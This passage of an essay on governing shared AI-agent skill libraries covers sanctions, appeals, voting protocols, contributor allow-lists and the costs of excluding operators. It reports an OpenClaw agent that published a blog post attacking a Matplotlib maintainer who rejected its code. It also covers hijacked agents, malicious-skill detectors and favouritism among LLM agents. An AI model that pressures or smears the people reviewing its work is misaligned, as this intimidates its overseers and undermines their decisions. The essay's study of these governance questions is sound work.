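The ratios don't prove that any one principle causes success, because Cox and colleagues analysed each principle separately and many cases lacked information on several of them. The communities' members also had a reason to watch one another, because people could use up the resources they shared. Users of a skill file mostly lack that reason.

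### What carries over to agents

#### Boundaries

Clear boundaries reassure people that strangers won't take what they leave for later, but drawing a line on a map isn't enough. In a survey that Ostrom cites, almost 80% of farmers in a community next to Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve knew nothing about the reserve or its limits. An agent without memory may know just as little at the start of every job, so the library's tools have to enforce the boundary on each request. The boundary should also apply to operators rather than agents, since agents are easy to copy.

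Boundaries can be flexible. Some African herders let neighbouring groups graze on their home territory in certain seasons, but keep priority there. A library could similarly let newcomers use a busy tool when established members don't need it.

#### Monitoring

Cox and colleagues found that it matters a lot whom the monitors answer to. In 27 of 29 successful communities, the monitors were users or accountable to users, compared with 1 of 9 that failed. In Nepal's Jylachitti Forest, for example, local users hired, paid and supervised the guards. In Dhulkhel Forest, the local authorities paid the guards, users did not help supervise them, and people were starting to take too much timber.

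Monitoring can also be a by-product of ordinary work. Farmers in one Peruvian community irrigate one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is taking water. A hosted tool similarly produces logs as it is used, and software can read them as fast as agents act. But usually only the managers see the logs. To be accountable to members, managers could publish how many operators they suspend and how many suspensions they reverse, and let an outside auditor check a sample. They also need to take reports from victims who don't belong to the library.

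#### Graduated sanctions

Graduated sanctions puzzled Ostrom at first. She had studied policing for 15 years and knew the economic argument that a penalty should outweigh the gain from the crime. Yet in many communities the first penalty was too small to affect anyone's calculations. She concluded that a small penalty serves mainly as information. Offenders learn that others have noticed but still trust them, and everyone else learns that people can't break the rules unnoticed. This information is valuable in a group whose members will cooperate as long as most others do.

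Because many agents have no memory of earlier jobs, the managers should send even the first warning to the operator. They should also count offences by operator, since otherwise an operator with ten accounts would get ten first warnings.

A gentle start works poorly when the offence is deliberate. In the running example, immediate and permanent exclusion deters an operator who would gain 40 units from each fraud. Suppose the managers instead give two warnings and exclude the operator on the third detection. The operator can commit frauds until the second warning arrives, then stop and keep access for good. With a 60% chance of detection each time, the operator can commit an average of 2/0.6, or about 3.3, frauds. Agents' speed adds to the problem, because an agent making 20 calls a minute makes 28,800 in the day that a person might take to review its first offence.

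Warnings protect honest operators from unreliable detectors. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest operators each period, and each flag is independent of earlier ones, an honest operator will be wrongly banned after an average of 20 periods if one flag triggers a ban, or 60 if three are required. The managers can keep much of this protection by reserving warnings for minor or ambiguous offences, such as uploading a duplicate skill, and excluding operators immediately for proven theft.

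#### Dispute resolution

People can honestly disagree about what a rule means, and Ostrom thought that settling such conflicts quickly keeps them from damaging trust. In the review by Cox and colleagues, 26 of 28 successful communities had a cheap, quick way to settle conflicts, but so did 8 of 14 that failed. Having one probably helps but isn't enough by itself.

An agent can write a hundred appeals as easily as one, so appeals can take far more work to review than to file. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already have this problem with reports of security flaws. According to an estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and some now get hundreds at once. Each report can take two to eight hours to handle. A library could allow one appeal per sanction and require a small deposit,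 refundable unless the appeal is frivolous.

Better initial evidence also reduces the work of handling appeals. The detector in the running example flags 78 agents, 48 of them honest. If all 78 appealed and each case took two hours, the managers would need 156 hours per period. Requiring a second, independent check before any exclusion would cut this to 20 cases and 40 hours.

The managers must also decide whether an agent keeps its access during an appeal. If a period is a month, leaving a flagged agent with the flaw-finding tool for one more day risks about 0.8 units of harm on average, while the loss to honest users from suspending its access is about 0.02 units. It makes sense to suspend access to that tool at once and leave the agent's other access in place until someone has heard the appeal.

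### The Deliberative Curation protocol

The protocol in *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) adapts several of these ideas to a knowledge base that AI agents write and review together.

1. **Reputation.** Each agent has a score of *α*/(*α* + *β*), with both numbers starting at 1. The system raises *α* when other agents accept its contribution or its vote matches the final decision. It raises *β* when they reject its contribution, when its vote goes against the decision, or when it receives a sanction. An agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75.
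2. **Tiers.** Newcomers can contribute, but their work gets extra scrutiny and they can't review. Established agents can review, and trusted agents can also dispute material already in the knowledge base.
3. **Decisions.** The system accepts a contribution if nobody objects within a set time, such as three hours. An objection triggers an optional discussion and then a vote, in which agents with better reputations have more weight. Nobody sees the other votes until voting closes.
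4. **Arbitration.** If the vote is unclear or someone contests it, an arbiter checks whether the process was fair. If someone contests that decision too, the case goes to human administrators.
5. **Sanctions.** Penalties rise from a warning to limits on activity, suspension of privileges and finally a ban. Serious offences count for more. Agents and operators can look up their current status, and not knowing the rules is no defence.
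6. **Quarantine.** An agent that seems broken gets less voting weight, and its contributions go to a low-priority queue, but this doesn't count towards a ban. The ordinary penalties apply if nobody repairs it in time.
7. **Notice to operators.** At the higher levels of sanction, the system tells the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it.

Both *α* and *β* shrink while an agent is inactive. Its score stays the same, but new evidence counts for more, so a long good record protects the agent less the longer it is idle. At the rate Johnson used, the agent with a score of 0.75 would fall to 0.69 after one more bad outcome today, or to 0.61 if that outcome came after 100 idle rounds.

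The quarantine rule is sensible but hard to apply. Johnson treats random errors as a sign of a fault, and a consistent bias related to the quality of the material as a sign of bad intent. But a hijacked agent could show a consistent bias even though its operator is innocent, and an attacker could add random errors to look broken. The system could initially place the same restrictions on both kinds of agent, faulty and malicious, and use the operator's response to tell them apart. That would mean notifying the operator much earlier than Johnson proposes.

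Johnson tested parts of the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents. The agents were simple programs of seven types, including honest agents, lazy ones that approved everything, and malicious ones that manipulated votes. In the moderate setting, 40% were honest and 10% malicious. In the stress setting, 25% were honest and 20% malicious. Each run had 1,000 contributions, about half of them good. The table gives the share of accepted contributions that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

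| Method | Moderate | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| One agent with a good reputation decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |
| Protocol with visible votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| Protocol without reputation | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Protocol without sanctions | 0.826 | 0.807 |

Hiding the votes made the biggest difference, because some agents were programmed to copy the reviewer with the highest reputation. Reputation helped more under stress. Discussion made no significant difference, although the simulation modeled it only as a small improvement in reviewers' accuracy.

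The full protocol and the version without sanctions scored the same because no agent committed enough offences to trigger a sanction. The simulation is therefore evidence for weighted, secret voting, but it did not test the ladder of penalties. It also left out arbitration and acceptance without a vote.

Johnson checked the protocol on real data by replaying human ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the programme in which users of X add context to posts. The protocol matched the programme's decisions 98.9% of the time, and a simple majority vote matched them 99.1% of the time. Weighting raters by reputation helped slightly on notes with few ratings and hurt on those with more than 200. A small library with few reviewers would probably benefit most from this weighting.

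### Sharing lists between projects

Vouch, which the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026, is a much simpler system for people who contribute to open-source software. In his launch post, under the username mitchellh, Hashimoto argues that projects could once trust newcomers because contributing took effort, and that AI has removed this barrier. Within about ten days, Vouch had just over 3,000 GitHub stars, according to Ecosyste.ms' *mitchellh/vouch* (2026).

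A project using Vouch keeps a text file of people it has approved and people it has "denounced". The software can automatically close code changes proposed by anyone who isn't approved. Maintainers add names by commenting on GitHub. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that newcomers to Hashimoto's own projects can get approval by introducing themselves and saying what they want to contribute. At launch, approved contributors couldn't approve others, but mitchellh later announced an update that lets a project name other people who can approve contributors.

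Vouch controls only write access. Someone whom a project has denounced can still download and use its code.

Projects can also use one another's lists, which saves a good contributor from applying to each one separately. However, one project's mistake can then exclude a person from every project that shares the lists. Suppose 20 projects each wrongly denounce 1% of the honest people who contribute to them. If every project honours every denunciation, an honest person who contributes to all 20 has an 18% chance of being excluded from all of them. Requiring denunciations from two projects would reduce this to 1.7%, but only if the projects judge independently instead of copying each other's lists.

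The projects also apply different standards. In *Vouch*, Willison quotes Hashimoto, who says he is "not the value police for the world" and that each project should decide for itself. One project may denounce people for submitting code written by AI, while another welcomes such code. A shared entry should therefore include the reason, the project that made the decision and an expiry date. If an appeal succeeds, the entry should be removed from every list that copied it.

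A mistaken approval can spread too. In *Show HN*, rosslazer describes an index that collects every public Vouch list on GitHub and scores each person, giving more weight to approvals by popular projects. The next planned step was to approve contributors automatically. With automatic approval, an attacker who gained one popular project's approval, or stole an approved account, could get past the first check at many other projects.

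The damage would be limited in open-source projects, because a maintainer still has to review the code before accepting it. An attacker, however, can use a flaw-finding tool as soon as a library grants access. Libraries can therefore share approvals fairly freely for low-risk contributions, but should check each applicant themselves before giving access to a dangerous tool.

### The Matplotlib agent

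Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the code slightly faster. Shambaugh rejected it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. In the post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent complained that he had closed the proposal because AI agents "aren't welcome contributors", not because the code was bad. The agent apologised the next day.

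In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for rejecting the agent's code. The first is that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to reduce its volunteers' workload. The second is that he had set this task aside to teach beginners how to contribute, which the agent's work didn't do. He had spent longer writing up the task than he would have spent making the change himself.

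The agent could have appealed on the grounds that Shambaugh had the facts wrong, that the rule didn't cover its proposal, or that he had applied the rule unfairly. These appeals would have had little chance, since MJ Rathbun was plainly an agent. Its real complaint was that the rule was a bad one. That is a reasonable argument, but it belongs in a discussion of the project's rules, where the maintainers can consider the rule's effects on everyone. An appeal should be about whether someone applied the existing rule correctly.

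One reader of Shambaugh's post objected that he could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code on its merits. The maintainers did decide that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running it to accept, but only after more discussion. Giving that as the original reason would also have hidden the rule from the agent's operator, who needed to know that the agent shouldn't be submitting code there without a person involved.

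The blog post put pressure on Shambaugh, who had made the decision, and he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. Sending the complaint to another maintainer would have given the agent a fair hearing and made attacking Shambaugh less useful. A library should also treat a personal attack on a reviewer as a separate offence. The original proposal deserved at most a warning, but the attack would justify suspending the operator's right to contribute.

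No one could have given the operator that warning, because nobody knew who the operator was. In a later post, Shambaugh reported that the operator had come forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent did. The operator had also left the agent running for six days after the attack. The agent's apology is poor evidence of reform when the person able to change its instructions did nothing during that time. A library can reasonably require operators to provide a working contact before their agents contribute, and to file any appeal personally.

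Whoever hears an appeal has to check the evidence carefully. The technology site Ars Technica's coverage of the dispute included quotations that Shambaugh never said, and the site later admitted that an AI tool had invented them.

### Who should decide

Different people can write the rules, suspend agents and hear appeals. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that the available controls depend on how much authority the parties share. A company can act alone on its own agents. Organisations that share a platform can agree on common rules, but none can enforce them everywhere. On the open internet, there may be no common authority.

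#### The registry's owner

The owner can act fastest because it controls the accounts and servers. If a hosted tool is helping someone break into a hospital's computers, the owner should act without waiting for a vote.

An owner with the power to act may use it badly or not at all. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) checked the OpenClaw ecosystem against 64 functions that a society needs according to a framework by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Ruan found public evidence of at most 19% of them and concluded that the ecosystem had "almost no active governance". The percentage depends heavily on the framework, which includes functions that a skill registry may not need, such as passing on values. ClawHub does hide skills and ban accounts. Still, the finding fits with the fact that the registry added most of its safeguards after the ClawHavoc attack.

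An owner that judges appeals against its own decisions has little reason to admit mistakes. It may also favour its own agents or customers, which is more serious when operators have no alternative.

#### Members by vote

Members often know more about local conditions than a distant official, and they are more likely to accept rules they helped write. Cox and colleagues found moderate support for participation. In Johnson's simulation, majority voting did much better than a single curator, though the agents were judging the quality of contributions rather than misconduct.

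A vote doesn't guarantee that ordinary members have power. Ostrom describes communities in which a local elite made most of the decisions, and expects the rules there to benefit mainly the elite. Cox and colleagues report a similar concern that powerful people can take over a system that looks participatory. In a Tanzanian village with poorly managed grazing land, for example, residents belonged to an assembly that was meant to make decisions but didn't work.

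Capture could be even easier in a library that lets agents vote. Johnson gives each newcomer very little weight, but someone who creates thousands of agents can still outvote the established ones. Operators who can afford more computing power can also build reputation faster by taking part more often. Giving each verified operator one vote would reduce both problems.

Fairer voting would still not protect outsiders from a member whom the other members find useful. Libraries could reserve seats on appeal panels for outsiders, or make harming them an offence that members can't vote to excuse.

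#### A federation

Several registries could agree on minimum rules and recognise one another's bans, so that an operator expelled for fraud can't move to the next one. They could also hear each other's appeals, so that owners don't judge themselves. Ostrom's nesting principle supports this arrangement, but it has the weakest evidence of her eight principles, and Cox and colleagues found that this evidence wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

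Reid and colleagues note that members of a federation may have conflicting incentives. A registry that depends on fees from large operators may be reluctant to enforce a ban on one of them. Sharing every decision would also spread mistakes, as with Vouch. It would be safer to share only bans for serious offences, after the operator has had a chance to appeal.

#### Governments

Governments can investigate crimes, compensate victims and compel people to reveal their identities. They can also provide a court of last resort. Farming communities in New Mexico still share water under agreements they reached in local courts more than a century ago.

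In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan argues that governments should play a limited role. Companies have good reason to build most of the systems agents need, because customers want agents that they can control and that work with other services. Chan finds that only one gap clearly requires a government, the lack of a way for agents' counterparties to verify official IDs. Otherwise, governments should monitor whether private systems are secure, fair to all agents and compatible with one another, and intervene further only if problems appear.

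This argument is less convincing for harm to outsiders, since customers don't usually choose an agent because it is safe for other people. Chan accepts a similar point about system-wide risks, and notes that US regulators standardised emergency halts in stock trading only after the crash of 1987. A government might therefore have to require registries to act on serious harm to outsiders, while letting them settle their own disputes over duplicate skills.

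Detailed rules from outside can also fail. The municipality of Dhulikhel in Nepal banned all harvesting of forest products, including the fallen twigs and leaves that villagers had always collected. Monitoring and compliance were poor, and the forest came under heavy pressure.

#### Agents themselves

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) gives libraries a reason to be cautious about letting agents decide cases, even though agents can read thousands of logs and complaints in the time a person needs for one. Chen put agents into groups with meaningless names and had them share points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points among itself, a member of its own group and a member of another group.

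A group name alone made agents give their own group only about 2 points more. The history of play mattered more, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested. In other runs, Chen replaced this history with an invented one. Favouritism almost disappeared when the agents saw everyone share equally, and when they saw their own group favour the other group, they favoured it too.

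Even the newest models favoured their own group after seeing an invented history of favouritism. GPT-6 Astra, which almost always split the points evenly in its own games, did so by 5.6 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 by only 0.8. When an individual's record conflicted with group membership, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more weight to the record, while the four smallest gave more weight to group membership.

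In other tests, which are closer to deciding on a sanction, most models would give up a point to publicly disown a group member who cheated. On three older models, the share of agents willing to do this fell by 56 to 81 percentage points if the rest of the group excused the cheating. Agents on a panel who see one another's opinions could excuse misconduct in the same way, so secret votes are as useful for appeals as for reviewing contributions. Hiding names and groups should also help, because favouritism fell to about zero when agents could not identify either.

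Even an unbiased panel of agents would need rules from somewhere. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that people should have a say in the values behind these institutions as long as people bear the consequences. The same argument applies to individual cases, because a wrongful ban takes tools away from a person or a company.

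A workable division of responsibilities would let the owner suspend a dangerous tool immediately and have agents collect the evidence. A few people from other operators or another registry would hear any appeal within a day or two, without knowing whose agent was involved. Members would vote on the rules but not on individual bans. Anyone who suffered a serious loss could still go to court, even if they had never heard of the library.

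## What exclusion costs an open ecosystem

The sixth premise of the case for exclusion is that the harm prevented outweighs the burden of the gate and the loss to honest users. Fair rules and quick appeals reduce that loss but don't eliminate it. A gate can also leave a library with fewer contributors, less privacy and less outside scrutiny, depending on which kind of openness it restricts.

### Three kinds of openness

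A project can be open in three senses: free to use, free to contribute to, and free to inspect and modify. Robles and German (2026) point out in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* that open-source licences guarantee all of these except the freedom to contribute. Anyone may copy and change the code, but the maintainers don't have to review or accept anyone's changes.

Some projects now restrict contributions while leaving the software free. Robles and German describe five, including Ladybird, a web browser that welcomes bug reports and testing but no longer accepts code from the public. With coding agents, maintainers can often make a change themselves faster than they can review a stranger's version. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of projects' AI policies, describes the same imbalance between the effort of producing code and evaluating it.

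| Example | Who can use it | Who can contribute | Who can inspect and modify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub skill | Anyone | Holders of a GitHub account at least a week old | Anyone |
| Ladybird | Anyone | Anyone for bug reports, only the maintainers for code | Anyone |
| Free hosted tool with secret code | Anyone | The owner | The owner |
| Members-only feed of software flaws, run on published code | Members | Members | Anyone for the code, members for the feed |

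A gate can therefore limit one kind of openness and leave the others intact. This is hardest with a skill, because an agent uses a skill by reading it, so managers can't stop an operator from using the file without also stopping that operator from inspecting it.

### Denying harmless use

Keeping a harmless user away from a skill file wastes value, because providing one more copy takes almost no resources. Suppose that proving an operator's identity takes 2 units of effort, and that 100 hobbyists would each get 1 unit of value from occasional use of the library. None of them will bother, so 100 units of value are lost even though nobody has accused the hobbyists of anything. Managers can avoid most of this loss by requiring proof of identity only for dangerous tools.

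Exclusion also ends defectors' harmless uses of shared tools and knowledge. A fraudster who also runs an honest translation business may serve its customers less well after a ban. Those customers did nothing wrong, so their loss should count, though some people will disagree.

Wikipedia's experience with Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses, provides some evidence about the honest people a gate shuts out. Wikipedia tries to block all editing through Tor, but the block has often failed. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) found 11,363 edits that had slipped through to the English edition between 2007 and 2018. Other editors were more likely to undo these edits, but by other measures the edits were similar in quality to those by newcomers and people without accounts. Fewer than 2% of the bans on Tor addresses cited vandalism,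 while 77% mentioned Tor.

The people who got through the block may differ from those who would come if Wikipedia lifted it. Wikipedia also has a good reason for the block. As *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) explains, Wikipedia enforces its bans by blocking internet addresses, and Tor would give banned users an easy way back. A library that wants its bans to last has the same problem, because the measures that stop a fraudster from returning also stop honest people who have reasons to hide their identity.

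### Contributors put off by registration

*The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) provides the best evidence on how access restrictions affect contributions. Hill and Shaw studied 136 wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), mostly on subjects such as games and television. Anyone could edit these wikis without an account until each wiki's administrators had the company require one.

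Hill and Shaw compared edits in the eight weeks before and after each switch. They estimated each wiki's own trend and looked for a sudden jump at the switch, so that existing growth or decline wouldn't distort the result. They counted an edit as bad if somebody later undid it completely.

| Weekly figure for a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits | 44 | 10 | −77% |
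| Edits that other users kept | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The rule deterred a much larger share of the bad edits than of the good ones, but good edits were so much more common that the wikis lost about six of them for each bad edit they avoided. The rise in new accounts is uncertain, because it shrank when Hill and Shaw left out the largest wikis. Surprisingly, people who already had accounts also made fewer good edits. Hill and Shaw think this happened because contributions from strangers, even poor ones, give regular members something to respond to.

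The study has no comparison group of similar wikis that still allowed unregistered editing. The administrators also chose when to make the change. Good edits rose on 50 of the wikis. Hill and Shaw don't claim that the results apply to wikis that never introduced the rule.

Results were better on Portuguese Wikipedia, which began requiring accounts for editing in October 2020. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia*, the number of edits that users undid within 48 hours fell by 44% to 47% compared with a year earlier. Administrators blocked 76% to 86% fewer users. The number of human edits that other users left in place fell by 0.9% in the first three months, then rose by 2% and 6% in the next two quarters.

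In those first three months, however, the monthly average across all Wikipedias rose by 13.5%, so a flat result could hide some loss. The Wikimedia Foundation compared the result with a forecast of what would have happened without the rule and found no statistical evidence of a loss. Farsi Wikipedia's results were closer to Hill and Shaw's. During a similar restriction there in late 2021, the foundation recorded an 18% fall in kept edits over eight weeks and a 51% fall in blocks.

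Bayer (2021), in *IP editors, inclusiveness and empathy, cyclones, and world heritage*, notes that Hill and Shaw used stronger statistical methods than the foundation did for Portuguese Wikipedia. But Bayer also says Wikipedia might lose less from requiring accounts than the Wikia wikis did, because it has invested in features that help new account holders, which people who edit without an account never see.

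These results apply only partly to AI agents. All three cases involved restrictions on contributing, and readers could still use every page. An agent can fill in a registration form in seconds, so a simple account requirement would probably deter fewer operators than it did wiki editors. Requiring a deposit or identity documents might deter more operators, because a person has to supply them.

A bad contribution can also do more damage in a skill registry than on a wiki. A wiki editor can undo vandalism with a click, but a malicious skill may steal passwords before anyone removes it. Losing six good contributions to prevent one bad one is therefore not worthwhile for a wiki, but it could be for a registry. Systems such as SkillClaw learn from their users' sessions, so restricting who can use them would also reduce contributions.

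### Power, tracking and separate clubs

#### Power for the gatekeeper

A threat that deters fraud can also help managers exploit honest operators. In the running example, future access is worth 90 units, and an operator who can't replace it might accept a higher fee or a demand to stop using a competing library.

Competition limits this power but also weakens the deterrent. If a rival library offers 8 of the 10 units, an operator who leaves loses only 2 units per period, so the managers can't demand much. But the threat of a ban then outweighs gains from misbehaving of only up to 11 units, compared with 54 without the rival. The rival could restore the deterrent by honouring the first library's bans, but an operator whom the first library treats unfairly would then have no alternative library.

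Controlling contributions also gives managers power over which features a project gets and who might later maintain it. Robles and German point out that a user who needed an unpopular feature could once improve its chances by writing the code, but in a gated project can only ask for it. They also expect insiders to favour people like themselves when choosing new contributors, which could narrow the pool of future maintainers. They offer these as open questions and haven't measured the effects. An open licence gives users some protection because they can copy the project and change their own version. Operators denied access to a hosted tool may not have that option.

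#### Tracking operators

Exclusion also requires records of who did what. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) recommends tracing agents' identities, permissions and actions over time and across systems. An investigator could use such records to work out how several agents committed a fraud together, but a competitor could also use them to learn which suppliers a company is considering.

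Requiring even a simple account can be a problem for someone at risk. In the Wikimedia Foundation's survey of 19 Portuguese editors, 14 supported the account rule and 4 opposed it. One opponent said that people who had been bullied might prefer to contribute without an account to protect their privacy. Irreplaceable pseudonyms would partly address this objection.

#### Incompatible clubs

If each library controls its own access, improvements may stop spreading between them. If a fault in a skill affects each agent about once in 1,000 periods, 1,000 agents sharing one library would encounter it about once per period. If those agents were split evenly among four libraries that don't share reports, each group of 250 would encounter it about once every four periods and might have to work out the repair separately. An operator who needed tools from all four libraries would also have to pass four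 identity checks.

Common standards can reduce these losses. Clubs that admit different members can still accept the same credentials and share repairs with one another. They have less reason to do so when they compete for customers, because an exclusive repair is a selling point.

### Fewer eyes on faults

Outsiders often find problems that a registry's owner has missed. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from three catalogues and GitHub. They found seven abandoned code repositories that an attacker could take over, and two of the catalogues still directed users to them. The problem affected 121 skills, one with more than 1,000 recorded installations. They also found 12 working passwords and access keys that authors had left in their skills.

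They could do this because anyone could download the skills. If a registry gave access only to approved operators, its critics would need approval too, and its owner may be slow to admit people who are likely to embarrass it. One remedy is for an independent body to grant separate research licences.

Inspection can be risky for dangerous items, since an attacker who reads a flaw-finding tool's code might be able to run it elsewhere. Managers could let a few outside auditors examine such a tool under supervision. For an ordinary skill, the benefit of letting everyone inspect it is probably much greater than the risk.

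### Open-source licences

Many developers share their work under open-source licences, which rule out exclusion based on conduct. The standard definition, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), bars licences from discriminating against any person or group and from forbidding any field of use, such as business or genetic research. Everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights and may pass the software on.

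According to the annotations, the first rule brings in the greatest diversity of contributors, and the second keeps commercial users in the community. The right to redistribute removes the temptation to give up long-term gains for short-term ones. Without it, the annotations warn, "there would be lots of pressure for cooperators to defect". Defecting here seems to mean taking shared work private, so by this reasoning restricting access can itself be a kind of defection.

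A term such as "no one may use this skill for fraud" would therefore disqualify a licence from being open source. But the definition doesn't oblige anyone to run a server for a fraudster, so a library can publish its code under an open-source licence and still refuse a banned operator's calls to its hosted tools. It can also refuse to send that operator a skill file, but any member may lawfully pass on a copy. To get a legal right to stop this, the managers have to give up the open-source licence for that file.

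Some developers favour licences with conduct terms. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke's Hippocratic License, for example, forbids uses that violate human rights. Supporters argue that people who write software share some responsibility for what others do with it, and shouldn't have to supply those who use it to hurt people. They distinguish conduct rules from discrimination because the rules apply to everyone and people can choose to obey them. Authors can also sue over violations, and employees can cite the terms when refusing to work on a harmful project.

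Critics reply that somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and that vague terms may deter careful companies while criminals ignore them. Terms can also conflict. An agent that combines ten skills, each with its own conduct rules, has to satisfy all of them, and its operator may need a lawyer to find out whether that is possible.

The critics seem to have the better argument on fraud and theft, since both are already illegal and a licence adds little. Conduct terms could make more difference to lawful uses that an author finds objectionable, such as some kinds of surveillance. But people also disagree most about these uses, so a library that adopted such terms for every skill would probably lose many honest contributors.

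### The break-even point

The running example gives a rough idea of when exclusion does more good than harm. The detector flags 30 of the 50 defectors and an average of 47.5 of the 950 honest agents. If the managers exclude every flagged agent, the honest agents lose 475 units per period. Exclusion is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than about 16 units of harm per excluded defector per period (475/30).

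In general, the harm prevented per excluded defector has to be greater than

(1 − *p*)*fL* / (*pd*)

where *p* is the share of agents that defect, *d* the share of defectors that the managers catch, *f* the share of honest agents that they wrongly exclude, and *L* what each of those honest agents loses.

| Change to the example | Loss to honest agents | Defectors kept out | Break-even harm per defector |
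|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 475 | 30 | 16 |
| Appeals restore honest agents' access after a tenth of the period | 47.5 | 30 | 1.6 |
| The managers withhold only the flaw-finding tool, worth 1 unit | 47.5 | 30 | 1.6 |
| Two independent checks must both flag an agent | 24 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Half of the excluded defectors return or use old copies | 475 | 15 | 32 |
| Only 1% of agents defect | 495 | 6 | 83 |
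| The gate makes the library 5% less valuable to the remaining honest agents | 926 | 30 | 31 |

A quick appeal helps because it ends the loss to honest agents while the defectors stay out, but appeals take work. If all 77.5 flagged agents appeal and each case takes effort worth 1 unit, the break-even point rises from 1.6 to about 4.2 units. If some defectors win their appeals, it rises further.

A milder penalty helps only if it reduces the honest agents' loss by a larger proportion than it reduces the harm prevented. Cutting every ban to half a period would halve both, so the break-even point would still be 16 units of harm over a full period. Withholding only the flaw-finding tool is far better, because it prevents 60 units of harm per defector in the earlier example and needs to prevent only 1.6 to break even.

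The policy with the lowest break-even point isn't always the best one. Requiring two checks instead of one lets 12 more defectors keep their access. If the managers withhold the whole library, one check therefore does better once exclusion prevents more than about 38 units of harm per defector. The managers could get much of the benefit of both policies by suspending an agent after one check and using the second as a quick appeal.

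The last row of the table adds a loss that managers may easily overlook. If registration discourages enough contributors to make the library 5% less valuable, the other 902.5 honest agents together lose 451 units, almost as much as the wrongly excluded agents lose. No individual has a reason to complain about losing half a unit, and the people who would have contributed may never say that registration discouraged them.

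The calculation leaves out deterrence. If the threat of exclusion stops some operators from defecting, the harm prevented counts in favour of exclusion. The calculation also leaves out the managers' wages and the privacy that operators give up, which count against exclusion.

### Measures that leave access open

Exclusion may pass this test and still be worse than another way of preventing the same harm. A library can instead check skills before publishing them, limit particular actions for everyone, or rely on the law to make operators pay for the harm they cause.

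#### Checking before publication

Some editions of Wikipedia hold edits by new and unregistered users until a trusted editor approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 editions that adopted this system. They found that it greatly reduced the number of bad edits that readers saw. They also found some evidence that people without accounts contributed less, but no clear drop in contributions from first-time editors with accounts. About 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits went unpublished came back, and the system reduced that figure by only about 2%.

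The study could have missed moderate effects, but the losses still look much smaller than those Hill and Shaw found. An editor whose work is waiting for approval has at least been able to submit it. The main drawback is the time that reviewing takes. German Wikipedia has tens of thousands of volunteers and handles nearly all its reviews within a day, while other editions have struggled to find enough people to do the reviewing.

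A skill registry would need automated help to screen skills, and detectors vary widely in accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, trained one that caught 95.6% of malicious skills from unfamiliar sources but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), the most balanced detector caught 86.6% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 620 of 4,000 harmless ones (15.5%). *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a system that did better by checking whether a suspicious effect disappears when the skill is off and whether the advertised task needs that effect. On one benchmark, it caught about 96% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged under 5% of the others.

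Even at those rates, if 2% of 1,000 new skills were malicious, the system would hold back about 19 of them along with up to 49 harmless ones. But a false alarm delays one skill and doesn't cut an operator off from the library. Checking the project a skill comes from can also correct many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 flagged combinations of skill and repository, and only 15 still looked suspicious in context.

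ClawHub already has some of these powers. OpenClaw's *API and trust* explains that the registry can hold, quarantine or revoke a release until its owner fixes the problem or a moderator restores it. These measures are suitable for dealing with poisoned skills, but not with the misuse of sound ones.

#### Limits on particular actions

A limit that applies to everyone doesn't require a detector to identify the defectors. Suppose the flaw-finding tool searches a program only after the operator proves that they control it, and each of the 950 honest operators loses 0.1 units per period by providing the proof, or 95 in total. If the limit worked perfectly, it would prevent a total of 3,000 units of harm by the 50 defectors, including the 20 that the detector misses.

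Withholding the tool from flagged agents prevents 1,800 units of harm, while honest agents lose 47.5 units. The limit is therefore better if it blocks more than about 62% of the harm. It also gives honest newcomers access from the first day.

Limits work less well when the harmful action looks the same as a useful one. It is hard to write a rule for the translation skill that blocks false invoices but allows real ones. A cap on the number of letters might slow a fraudster, but would also affect a busy export company. Managers can exempt established users from such caps, as GitHub does with its new limits on proposed code changes from outsiders, although this brings back some of the problems of deciding whom to trust.

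#### Operator liability

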